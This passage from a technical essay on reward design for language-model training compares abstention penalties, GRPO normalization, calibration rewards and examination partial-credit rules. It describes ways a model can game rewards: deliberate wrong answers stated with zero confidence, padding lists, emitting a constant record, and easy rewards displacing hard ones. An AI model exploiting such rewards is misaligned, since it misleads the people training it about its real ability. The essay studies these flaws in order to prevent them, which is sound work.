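The same arithmetic applies to a single field if a right value earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong value earns −λ. The model should fill in the field only if its best guess has a probability above λ/(1+λ) of being right. Under exact match, a blank and a wrong value both earn 0, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than a blank.

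Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. They prove that if every answer scores either 0 or 1, and "I don't know" always scores 0, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. When they asked an open model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

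They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the prompt and penalizing errors by $t/(1-t)$. (For a threshold of 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a penalty of 4 to commercial systems that answer from a collection of documents, because they should answer only when they are at least 80% sure.

A designer can reward blanks instead of penalizing errors. Adding λ to all three rewards and dividing by 1+λ gives 1 for a right value, λ/(1+λ) for a blank and 0 for a wrong one, and keeps the threshold the same. But the average reward becomes harder to interpret, because with a threshold of 0.75, a model that leaves every field blank scores 0.75. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss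 of performance, particularly in larger models.

A blank province field in an incident record can also mean that the press release doesn't give a province. The verifier can check that claim against the gold answer, so the designer should have the model write "not stated" in that case and leave the field blank only when it is unsure. "Not stated" then earns 1 if correct and −λ if wrong, like any other value.

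### Training that ignores the size of the penalty

These thresholds matter only if the size of λ affects training, and under standard GRPO it often doesn't. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which also inflates small credits. In a group with four right answers and four wrong ones, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether λ is 1 or 9. The penalty's size has an effect only in groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare in their training runs and became rarer as training continued.

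In a group of two, an answer paired with an abstention gets an advantage of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Training therefore encourages answering when the answer is more likely right than wrong, so the threshold for answering is 0.5 even if the designer set λ to 9.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and HotpotQA questions. Each prompt stated a target accuracy, which set the penalty for errors. With the usual division by the standard deviation, the model abstained about equally often at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. When they subtracted the group's mean without dividing, the model learned to adjust how often it abstained to the target. Averaged over eight benchmarks, it abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

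That is still below the target of 90%. Most of the shortfall came from questions about facts the model hadn't learned. On SimpleQA-Verified, a factual test, accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the target. Even the right penalty can't make a model cautious if it can't identify which of its answers are doubtful.

Large penalties also caused a problem during training. At a target of 0.9, the penalty for an error is nine times the reward for a right answer, and such prompts can dominate the updates. To counter this, He and colleagues multiplied all the rewards for a prompt by a factor that shrinks as the target rises, without changing the threshold. They phased in this scaling because applying it in full from the start kept the model from learning to distinguish the targets.

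A designer who uses one fixed λ needs only the first change, dropping the division. Dropping it also keeps small credits small. List rewards usually take more than two values, so the penalty's size has some effect even with the division, but the threshold may differ from the one the designer chose.

### Asking for a confidence as well as an answer

Another option is for the model to state its confidence in each value, so that users can apply their own thresholds. If the reward is the Brier score alone, however, a deliberately wrong answer can score better than an honest one. A model that is 60% sure of Kandahar can expect −0.24 for reporting that honestly. If it writes "Atlantis" with a confidence of zero, it is perfectly calibrated and earns 0, the highest possible score.

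Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding the Brier score to a reward for correctness:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and its true confidence. Kandahar now earns 0.36 and Atlantis still earns 0.

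Weighting the Brier term too heavily can make a deliberate error score higher than an honest answer. If the term is multiplied by $k$, an honest answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - kp(1-p)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p < 1 - 1/k$. With $k = 2$, a deliberate error scores higher than any honest answer less than 50% likely to be right. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has the same flaw with a weight of 1 when the answer is less than about 65% likely to be right.

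Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed. After training, the model's accuracy by question difficulty was as follows.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
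| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a Brier weight of 2, the model lost the largest share of its accuracy on hard questions, where it was least likely to be right and deliberate errors were most advantageous. By the end of some runs, it was answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward had almost no effect on accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another. The theory correctly identified which rewards could cause this failure, but it did not predict in which runs the failure would occur.

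Damani and colleagues report large gains in calibration with little loss of accuracy when using the safe weight of 1. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. After training on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone. On six other datasets, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46. This is a clear improvement, but the stated confidence would still often mislead a user who relied on it.

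This reward is closely related to the penalties for abstention. Suppose the model states a confidence $c$, and the grader applies the penalty rule at every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, treating the model as having answered wherever $t$ is below $c$. If each threshold has a weight of $2(1-t)$, the totals are

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

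for a right and a wrong answer. These are exactly the rewards that Damani and colleagues use. Tan and colleagues prove that any continuous, non-negative weighting with a finite total up to each confidence gives a rule under which neither a false confidence nor a deliberate error earns more than honesty. A designer who cares most about one range of thresholds can therefore give that range more weight.

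A model filling in an incident record could give a confidence for each field, and the rewards for the fields could be added up. Hu and Kash note that a weighted sum of proper scores is still proper for all the parts together, as long as the weights are positive. The weights matter when the model can't represent the truth exactly and has to trade accuracy on one part for accuracy on another. All the experiments above used single answers that were either right or wrong, and Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work.

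### Scoring beliefs about whole records

Separate confidences can't express how the parts depend on each other. A model may know that the gold list is either {A} or {B, C}, but item by item it can only say that each name is roughly as likely as not. Kernel scores, a family of proper rules that Waghmare and Ziegel describe, can score a belief about the whole record. The designer chooses a distance $d$ between records. If $g$ is the gold record, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent outputs for the same prompt, the penalty is

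$$\mathbb{E}\,d(X,g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,d(X,X').$$

The first term is the average distance from the gold record. The second gives back half the average distance between the model's own outputs, so that an unsure model isn't penalized for varying its answers. The rule is proper if the distance meets a technical condition. For lists, one suitable distance is the square root of the number of items on which two lists differ, and it makes the rule strictly proper.

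In the earlier example, the expected penalty is 0.92 for always writing {B} and 0.96 for always writing {A}. Writing {A}, {B, C} and {B} together with their true probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 reduces the expected penalty to 0.47.

The trainer needs many outputs to estimate the penalty in a kernel score. A group of 16 requires 16 comparisons with the gold record and 120 between outputs. GRPO already generates the group, but the reward for one output would then depend on the others. A bigger drawback is that the model learns to give each answer as often as it estimates that answer to be correct. A user who asks once gets {B} a quarter of the time, and finding the list to which the model assigns the highest probability takes repeated sampling. Kernel scores therefore suit users who want a forecast more than those who want one finished record.

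### What the guarantee assumes

A proper scoring rule guarantees only that honest answers get the highest expected score from the verifier. If the gold answers contain consistent errors, such as the press office's odd spelling, the rule still rewards a model for predicting them.

False positives also lower the threshold. If the verifier accepts a wrong item with probability $\varepsilon$, an item is worth listing when $p$ exceeds $(t-\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $t$ is the intended threshold. With $t = 0.75$ and a false positive rate of 20%, the actual threshold is about 0.69. If the false positive rate is above 75%, even items that are certainly wrong are worth listing.

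The theory also assumes the model has one exact probability for each outcome. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) examines forecasters whose beliefs are ranges, such as a 50% to 70% chance of rain. Ordinary proper scoring rules can't elicit such a range, and they don't determine whether a model with that belief should answer when the threshold for answering is 60%.

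A rule can reward honesty and still give the model little reason to learn more. Chen and Yu measure this incentive as the expected rise in the honest score, $H$, when a forecaster gathers more evidence. Suppose a model's best guess at the province is 30% likely to be right, and closer reading would raise this to 45%. With λ = 1, it should leave the field blank in either case, so closer reading doesn't improve its score. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, closer reading raises the expected score from 0.09 to 0.20.

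A high penalty early in training could teach a weak model to leave everything blank, and it would then get no training signal. It seems safer to start with a low penalty and raise it as the model improves.

### Why a proper rule can still be hackable

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every reward is hackable over the set of all policies, which may seem to contradict properness. The theorem holds because policies can mix their outputs. Suppose one policy is best by both reward and quality, and another is worst by both. (If no such pair exists, the reward is already hackable.) A model can follow the best policy some of the time and the worst policy otherwise.

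Suppose a third policy earns the same reward as a mixture that follows the best policy 60% of the time, but has only the quality of a 40% mixture. The 50% mixture then earns less reward than the third policy but has higher quality, so the two measures disagree. Such disagreements are avoided only if every policy matches the same mixture on both measures, in which case reward and quality rank all policies identically.

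Skalse and colleagues prove that the result holds even among only the policies that earn nearly the highest reward, or only those that almost always give the same output. It fails for finite sets of policies, where some reward that ranks policies differently from quality is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the finite-set theorem by adding a condition. For a model that writes one output per prompt, the condition is that the policies must not all be mixtures of the same two policies.

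Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally valuable rooms. A reward that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward that counts a single room is hackable, because the robot would score higher by cleaning that room than by cleaning the other two.

The theorem and the guarantee are compatible because properness concerns only which report is best, while unhackability requires reward and quality to agree on every pair of policies, including pairs of bad ones. Two proper rules can rank bad reports differently. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, the reward is the Brier score, and the user measures quality by the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

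| Stated probability | Reward (Brier) | Quality (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.250 | −0.693 |
| 0.70 | −0.210 | −0.611 |
| 0.88 | −0.242 | −0.726 |

Both measures are highest at the honest report of 0.7. But a model that moves from 0.50 to 0.88 gains reward and loses quality, which is gaming as defined at the start. If training stops there, the user has a worse model, even though the honest report would still score best.

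## What examinations show about marking partly right answers

Examiners have deducted marks for wrong answers since at least 1920. The exam question most like a list field is "select all that apply", which doesn't reveal how many options are right. A student who ticks every option is like a model that names every armed group in the country. *Multiple Choice Scoring Rules*, a help page for a testing platform, points out that ticking everything scores 100% if right options earn a point and wrong ones carry no penalty.

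People also tick too many options without trying to game the scoring. In *INPRESS*, a survey of what 303 respondents knew about invasive pressure monitoring, the average score on one question was 0.82 when only right selections counted. It fell to 0.16 when wrong selections reduced the score, because many respondents had ticked wrong options alongside the right ones.

### The nursing examination's rules

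The NCLEX is the licensing examination for nurses in the United States. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's new to NCLEX?*, nearly 330,000 people took the version for registered nurses in 2025. Until April 2023, each answer was marked either entirely right or entirely wrong. The examination now also gives partial credit under three rules, which are listed in the 2026 *NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* from NCSBN, the council of nursing boards that runs the examination.

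- Plus/minus scoring applies where candidates may select any number of options. A right option earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 point, and a negative total becomes zero.
- Zero/one scoring applies where the question fixes the number of choices. A right option earns 1 point and a wrong one costs nothing.
- Rationale scoring applies to linked answers, such as a risk and the evidence for it. A pair earns its point only if both parts are right.

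NCSBN (2021) set out the zero floor in its plans for the new examination. *Future Enhancement* (Williams and Betts, 2025) describes the same floor for a Canadian nursing examination that was due to adopt partial credit in January 2026.

Dickison (2021), in *Next Generation NCLEX (NGN) Forum Video Transcript*, illustrates the first two rules with a question about which of five countries are in North America. A candidate who picks France, Mexico and Canada but misses the United States earns 1 point out of 3 under plus/minus scoring and 2 under zero/one scoring. Dickison says NCSBN moved away from all-or-nothing marking partly because some new questions are grids with up to 15 boxes, and a candidate with one wrong box would have scored the same as one who knew nothing. Exact match creates the same problem for long records.

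The change seems to have made the examination more precise. In *Clinical Judgment Assessment*, Muntean and Betts (2026) report that the standard error of candidates' scores fell by about 20%. A test would need about 56% more questions of the same kind to get that reduction from length alone. Partial credit probably explains only some of the improvement, because the new examination also added case studies and raised the minimum number of scored questions from 60 to 70.

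Zero/one scoring needs no deduction because candidates can't pad their answers. If a candidate must pick exactly $k$ options and $X$ of them are right, deducting a point for each wrong one gives

$$X - (k - X) = 2X - k,$$

which ranks all answers in the same order as $X$. GRPO would also give them the same advantages. Guessing still earns a lot, however. Jordan (2009), in *Random Guess Scores*, calculates that a student who picks the stated number of options at random gets, on average, a share of the credit equal to the share of options that are right. That is 60% for the North America question, compared with 10% under all-or-nothing marking.

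A reward designer can do the same by having the prompt state the number of items. This suits tasks where users will also know the number. Otherwise, the model would learn to rely on information it won't have after training.

### What the zero floor does

Plus/minus scoring is the additive rule with a penalty of 1, so without the floor an option is worth ticking only if it is more likely right than wrong. The floor removes that threshold for a candidate who has nothing to lose. Suppose a candidate has ticked nothing and is considering one option, which has probability $p$ of being right. The expected score from ticking it is

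$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1 \quad\text{without the floor, and}\quad p \quad\text{with it.}$$

At $p = 0.5$, the guess has an expected score of 0 without the floor and 0.5 with it. At $p = 0.1$, the expected score is −0.8 without the floor and 0.1 with it, so with the floor even a wild guess scores higher on average than a blank.

A candidate with one certain right answer has a point to lose, so a single extra guess is worth making only if $p$ is above 0.5. But two wrong guesses also lose only that one point, because the floor raises a total of −1 to 0. If the two guesses are independent and each is right with probability $p$, the expected total is $p^2 + 2p$, which exceeds the certain 1 point when $p$ is above about 0.41.

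The table gives the average score for a candidate who ticks options at random on a six-option question with the floor.

| Number of right options | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 | Tick 5 | Tick 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |

Without the floor, every average in the first row would be negative and every average in the second would be zero.

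The last row shows that ticking every option can still earn points. If $m$ of $n$ options are right, it scores $m - (n-m) = 2m - n$. This is positive whenever more than half are right, and the floor doesn't affect positive scores. With five right options out of six, ticking everything earns 4 of the 5 points. The penalty stops this strategy from earning points only when at most half the options are right, though Hensel (2021), in *Overview of Next Generation Questions*, says that it keeps students from gaming the system by selecting everything.

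The second row alternates because of the floor. After an even number of ticks, the total may be zero, in which case another tick can gain a point but can't lose one. After an odd number, the total is either at least 1, so a wrong tick loses a point, or at most −1, so a right tick gains nothing.

Test preparation companies already teach students to take advantage of partial credit. In *Response Strategies for Next-Generation NCLEX Item Types*, a guide from Elsevier, Babcock, Brunnert and Jimenez (2023) advise students who know little about a question to mark an odd number of options, such as three out of six. They say students who are sure of two or more right options should mark only those, while students who have ruled out at least two options but know no right ones should mark many. Babcock and colleagues think questions in which every option is right are very rare, but NCSBN doesn't publish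 the figures.

The same floor in a reward would encourage a model to guess when it knows least. It would also hide differences between bad lists. Suppose the gold list is "Taliban, Haqqani network", and each correct name earns 1 point while each wrong name loses 1. An output with both groups and two wrong names scores 0. With the floor, an output with both groups and 20 wrong names also scores 0. Without the floor, the longer list would score −18, and training would discourage it more strongly.

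A floor on each field is especially harmful because a wrong value then earns the same as a blank, so guessing carries no penalty, as under exact match. Hensel reports that the nursing examination applies the floor separately to each column or group of a grid question, which gives candidates a new chance to guess without penalty in each one. A designer who wants to avoid very large negative rewards can limit the number of items in a list instead.

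Jordan describes another rule for questions with an unknown number of right answers. If $n$ options are right and the student ticks more than $n$, the examiner marks only the worst $n$ choices. When three of six options are right, ticking all three and one wrong one earns two thirds of the credit, and ticking all six earns nothing. This is harsher on long lists than the smaller of precision and recall, which would give 0.75 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. But wrong choices still lose no credit if the student ticks $n$ options or fewer.

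### The same answers under forty rules

In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) collected 41 scoring rules from earlier research and used them to mark answers that dental students in Göttingen had already given. The comparison covers 40 of the rules because the other one fits only questions with four options.

The data included 1,931 answers to questions that state how many options to choose and 828 answers to questions that ask whether each of several statements is true. Four of the rules gave average scores ranging from 0.50 to 0.98 on the first type and from 0.02 to 0.96 on the second.

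| Rule | Stated number of choices | True-or-false statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if entirely right, −1 otherwise | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1 if entirely right, 0 otherwise | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Share of options judged correctly minus share judged wrongly | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Share of options judged correctly | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The choice of rule can decide whether a student passes, because the university has a fixed pass mark of 60%. But some of these differences would have no effect on a model trained with GRPO. The first rule doubles the score from the second and subtracts 1. GRPO's rescaling within each group cancels both changes, so each output would get the same advantage under either rule, even though the first averages 0.02 on the true-or-false questions and the second 0.51. The third and fourth rules would also be equivalent.

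Switching from the second rule to the fourth would affect training, because only the fourth gives partial credit. If two training runs used different rules, a designer can't compare them by their average rewards and needs to score both models on the same separate measure.

The study is limited as a guide to reward design because the students had already answered, so changing the rule couldn't change their behaviour. A rule that looks harmless on old answers may encourage different answers once students or models learn how it works.

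Half of the 18 true-or-false questions also contained clues, such as a true statement being the longest. Students judged an average of 91% of the statements correctly on these questions and 84% on the others. A model could learn a similar shortcut if, for example, the prompt lists candidate groups and the right ones usually come first.

None of these rules has become standard. *Defining a Partial Credit Scoring Model for Multiple Response Test Items*, a conference abstract, proposes a method in which experts decide which combinations of options deserve partial credit. A reward designer could do the same for a field with four or five fixed options, which have at most 32 combinations, but not for an open list of names.

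### Which objections to negative marks apply to models

*Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) reviews 258 publications and finds 21 scoring rules for questions with one right answer. It compares the rules by chance score, the average score for someone who guesses every time. With five options, chance scores range from −2.20 points, under a rule that deducts 3 points for each error, to 0.84, under a rule that gives 0.8 points for a wrong answer.

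A widely used correction deducts $1/(n-1)$ points for each wrong answer on a question with $n$ options, so random guessing scores zero on average. With five options, the deduction is 0.25 points, and guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 20%. A student who can rule out one option therefore still gains on average by guessing.

An examination can be useless if guessing earns a high score. *Getting Lucky* (Foley, 2016) describes examinations in which guessing every answer can be an effective way to pass. A reward designer can check for the same problem by calculating the average reward a model would get if it chose its outputs using the scoring rule but not the input.

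The review by Kanzow and colleagues recommends giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise, with no deductions. Some of its reasons don't apply to training a model. One is that deductions may not be legally acceptable in countries such as Germany, where the limits protect students. *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations* (Rössler, Herrmann and colleagues, 2024) states that German examiners must not use negative marks, and none of the 27 German dental schools in its survey did.

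Another objection to deductions is that they make scores depend on students' attitude to risk as well as their knowledge. Of two students who know the same amount, the one more willing to guess may score higher. This is less of a problem for a model, because training pushes it towards whatever earns more reward. But its initial habits still matter, because a model that never leaves a field blank can't learn that a blank would have scored higher than a wrong answer.

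The review also criticizes the assumption behind the correction for guessing, that students either know an answer or guess blindly. Students often have partial knowledge, and some errors are slips, such as marking the wrong box. This flaw matters less in training because the penalty is meant to set a threshold for answering, not to estimate how many right answers were lucky.

Slips do have a counterpart in training, though, because the verifier may reject a right item. If it does so with probability $\delta$ and never accepts a wrong item, an item is worth listing only if

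$$p > \frac{t}{1-\delta},$$

where $t$ is the intended threshold. With $t = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the model gains nothing by listing even an item it is certain about. A designer whose gold answers contain many errors should therefore correct them or use a smaller penalty.

The most directly relevant objection to deductions is that they don't change students' ranking if everyone answers every question. Likewise, the size of the penalty has no effect in a GRPO group where every output fills in a single-value field.

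### Giving credit for partial knowledge

Right-or-wrong marking treats a student who narrows the answer down to two options and picks the wrong one the same as a student who has no idea. In the 1950s, the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed elimination testing, in which students cross out the options they believe are wrong. On a question with $k$ options, crossing out a wrong one earns 1 point and crossing out the right one costs $k-1$ points. If an option has probability $p$ of being right, crossing it out changes the expected score by

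$$(1-p) - (k-1)p = 1 - kp.$$

A student should therefore cross out every option with a probability below $1/k$.

This is the additive rule in another form. If $s$ options remain, dividing the score by $k$ gives $1 - s/k$ when the right option is among them and $-s/k$ when it isn't. The student therefore loses $1/k$ for each remaining option and gains 1 if one of them is right.

A reward designer can use the same formula with a different fee, $c$, when users want a shortlist. The model should then include every candidate with a probability above $c$. For candidates with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a fee of 0.25, listing the first two earns 0.30 on average, while listing only the first or all three earns 0.25. Coombs's fee would be too low for the province field. With 34 provinces, it would be about 0.03, so the model would do best to list every province with more than a 3% chance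 of being right.

*MCQ*, a short note by Wu, describes a trial of a more lenient version, in which crossing out the right option scores zero for the question. On a 60-question test of verbal comprehension, this version raised reliability (how consistently a test separates people) from 0.91 with ordinary marking to 0.95, about the improvement expected from adding 50 questions.

But the lenient version brings back the zero floor. A student who crosses out $j$ of five options at random earns $j(1 - j/5)$ on average, which is 1.2 points out of 4 if $j$ is two or three. A reply, *More "Oust The Incorrect"*, calculates expected scores for guessing and warns that experienced test takers look for such loopholes. Under Coombs's original penalty, crossing out any number of options at random earns zero on average.

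In 1965, the statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed asking students for a probability for each option and scoring them with a proper rule, such as a version of the Brier score. This distinguishes a student torn between two options from one torn between all five. *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items* (Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys, 1978) compared probability reports and rankings of the options with right-or-wrong scoring. Both alternatives were more reliable, first in an experiment that controlled how much partial information people had and then on vocabulary questions. Higher reliability doesn't prove that the scores measured knowledge better, since consistent overconfidence would also produce consistent scores.

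No scheme of this kind helps a student who is confidently wrong. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing on expected multiple-choice test* (1980) analyses six ways of answering and scoring, and proves that misinformation always leads to a lower expected score than complete ignorance. In training, a model that confuses Paktia with Paktika may also never produce the right name, which leaves no correct answer to reinforce, while a model that guesses at random will sometimes produce it.

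These schemes have had little influence on ordinary examinations. None of the dental schools surveyed by Rössler and colleagues used alternatives such as elimination or confidence marking.

### The partial credit model

NCSBN's computer chooses questions to suit each candidate, so two people with the same points may have answered questions of different difficulty. For this reason, NCSBN doesn't simply add up candidates' points. A partial credit question has a separate difficulty for each score point (NCSBN, 2023). Williams and Betts say the Canadian scores come from a statistical method called the partial credit model, which the psychometrician Geoff Masters published in 1982.

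The model gives each person an ability $\theta$ and gives a question with scores from 0 to $m$ a set of step difficulties $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$. The probability of scoring $x$ is

$$P(x \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{x} (\theta - \delta_j)\right)}{\sum_{k=0}^{m} \exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} (\theta - \delta_j)\right)},$$

where a sum with no terms is zero. The step difficulty $\delta_x$ is the ability at which scores of $x-1$ and $x$ are equally likely. With only two levels, the formula reduces to the Rasch model, a standard model for right-or-wrong questions.

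Suppose a question grades answers as useless, partly right or entirely right, and its two steps have difficulties of 1 and −1. At an ability of 0, the exponentials for the three grades are $e^0 = 1$, $e^{-1} = 0.37$ and $e^{-1+1} = 1$. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The table compares this question with one whose steps are in the opposite order.

| Ability | Steps 1, −1: useless | Partly right | Entirely right | Steps −1, 1: useless | Partly right | Entirely right |
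|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With steps of 1 and −1, the middle level is never the most likely, because it is more likely than the bottom level only for abilities above 1 and more likely than the top level only for abilities below −1. This can happen when the parts of an answer depend on each other, so that someone who gets one part right usually gets the rest right too.

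A reward designer could fit the model to outputs on the same prompts from several language models or from different stages of one training run. If few outputs reach the middle level, partial credit will rarely differ from exact match and may not be worth the risk of gaming.

The opposite pattern can signal a different problem. With step difficulties of −2 and 4, an output at an ability of 0 has a 0.12 probability of being wrong, 0.87 of being partly right and 0.02 of being entirely right. Shang and colleagues found that partial credit can stall training when most outputs are partly right and hardly any are entirely right. I know of no training experiment that has used step difficulties to predict a stall, so they can only help identify tasks that need a closer look.

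Researchers disagree about what it means when a later step has a lower difficulty than an earlier one, a pattern called disordered thresholds. David Andrich, who helped develop this family of models, argues that it shows the scoring levels aren't working as an ordered scale and that the examiner should investigate them. Raymond Adams, Margaret Wu and Mark Wilson argue that it shows only that few people score at the middle level, and that this level can still indicate more ability than the one below it.

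The formula supports the second view in one respect. The ratio of the probabilities of scores $x$ and $x-1$ is $e^{\theta - \delta_x}$, which rises with ability whatever the order of the steps. But this relationship is an assumption built into the formula, so it may not hold for a particular set of answers. A designer can check by comparing outputs from weaker and stronger models. If stronger models produce fewer useless outputs and more partly right ones, the middle level probably reflects progress, even if it is rare. If weaker models reach the middle level by listing every candidate, that level doesn't deserve credit.

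The partial credit model measures ability from answers that people have already given. It doesn't calculate which answer has the highest expected score, so a designer can't use it to decide how large a penalty should be or to predict whether a language model will gain by guessing. Its step difficulties aren't reward weights either, since a step may be hard without being useful. If a language model learned to tick every option on questions where most options are right, its scores would rise, and the partial credit model would produce a higher estimate of its ability.

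## Combining fields into one score

Each record needs a single reward, but the total can be unfair even when each field is scored fairly. Suppose the historian keeps a second record for each press release, with the five fields below. Most releases mention only the province, so a model could write the same record every time without reading the releases.

| Field | Constant answer | Releases for which it is right |
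|---|---|---|
| Province | Helmand | 12% |
| Civilians killed | 0 | 95% |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 99% |
| Buildings damaged | 0 | 96% |
| Weapons found | empty list | 90% |

Exact match scores each field sensibly, but the average over the five fields is 0.784. A model that reads every release and gets each field right 75% of the time would average only 0.75.

### Sums, products, minima, gates and bonuses

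The table compares three outputs for a release about a raid in Kandahar that mentions no deaths, losses, damage or weapons. One is complete, another has the right province but invents a damaged building, and the third is the constant record. The last column gives the constant record's average over all releases, assuming the fields are independent.

| Rule | Complete | One invented value | Constant record | Constant record, all releases |
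|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Weighted sum (province 0.6, others 0.1) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Product | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Gate on province, then equal sum | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Half for the sum, half for a complete record | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.44 |

The equal sum keeps a signal for every field, but it doesn't distinguish the model that read the release from the one that didn't. Unequal weights can separate the two if the designer knows which fields require reading.

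Taking the product or the minimum of the field scores stops a model from earning a high reward by getting only the easy fields right. When every field scores 0 or 1, both methods are equivalent to exact match, so a partly correct record scores 0, the same as an entirely wrong one. The two methods differ when fields can earn fractional scores. Five fields at 0.8 each give a product of 0.33 and a minimum of 0.8. The minimum depends only on the worst field, so a record with one field at 0.5 and four at 1 earns the same as a record with all five at 0.5.

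The gate keeps a constant record from scoring well and preserves the signal for the other fields, but only in outputs with the right province. A model can still take a shortcut and average 0.96 by reading only the province and filling in the other fields with its usual values.

The bonus for a complete record has no effect until a complete record appears in the group. Until then, every reward in the group is half the equal sum, and GRPO's rescaling cancels the factor of one half. Once a complete record appears, the bonus widens the gap between it and a nearly complete one.

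### Subtracting the constant record's score

A natural repair is to report how far a model has got beyond the best constant answer. If $b$ is that answer's average score, the adjusted score is

$$R' = \frac{R - b}{1 - b}.$$

The constant record now scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. A model with a raw average of 0.90 scores 0.54, which is a much better measure of how much it has learned.

Using $R'$ as the training reward doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO cancels any shift or positive rescaling of a group's rewards, as it did with the examination rules. This holds even if the designer calculates $b$ separately for each release, because all the outputs in a group answer the same release and so share the same $b$. Raising negative scores to zero would make the advantages worse, because every output below the baseline would then tie.

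Adjusting each field separately does change incentives, because it changes the fields' relative weights. Dividing each field's score by its own $1-b$ multiplies the weight of the province by 1.14 and that of the number of aircraft lost by 100. Aircraft would then carry 64% of the weight and the province less than 1%. The constant record would average zero, but the model would gain almost no reward for learning the province.

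Weights matter most when learning one field temporarily harms another. Suppose a model starts to read the releases and gets the province right 60% of the time, but its accuracy on each of the other fields falls to 80%. With equal weights it scores 0.76, so training pushes it back towards the constant record. With the weights in the table it scores 0.68, well above the constant record's 0.45. But if all the outputs in a group agree on the four easy fields, those fields cancel out and the province alone determines the advantages, whatever its weight.

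The designer should therefore base the initial weights on how much an error in each field harms the user. The designer can then compute the constant record's average score and adjust any field that gives that record too much credit.

### When an easy reward displaces a hard one

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, compared most of these rules in training. They rewarded Qwen3 models for correct answers to mathematics problems and added a second reward that was easy to earn. In one experiment, the second reward went to answers under 200 tokens. In another, it imitated a flawed grader by going to negative final answers, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table gives the percentage of test problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts.

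| Reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal sum | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Minimum | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
| Gate on correctness | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

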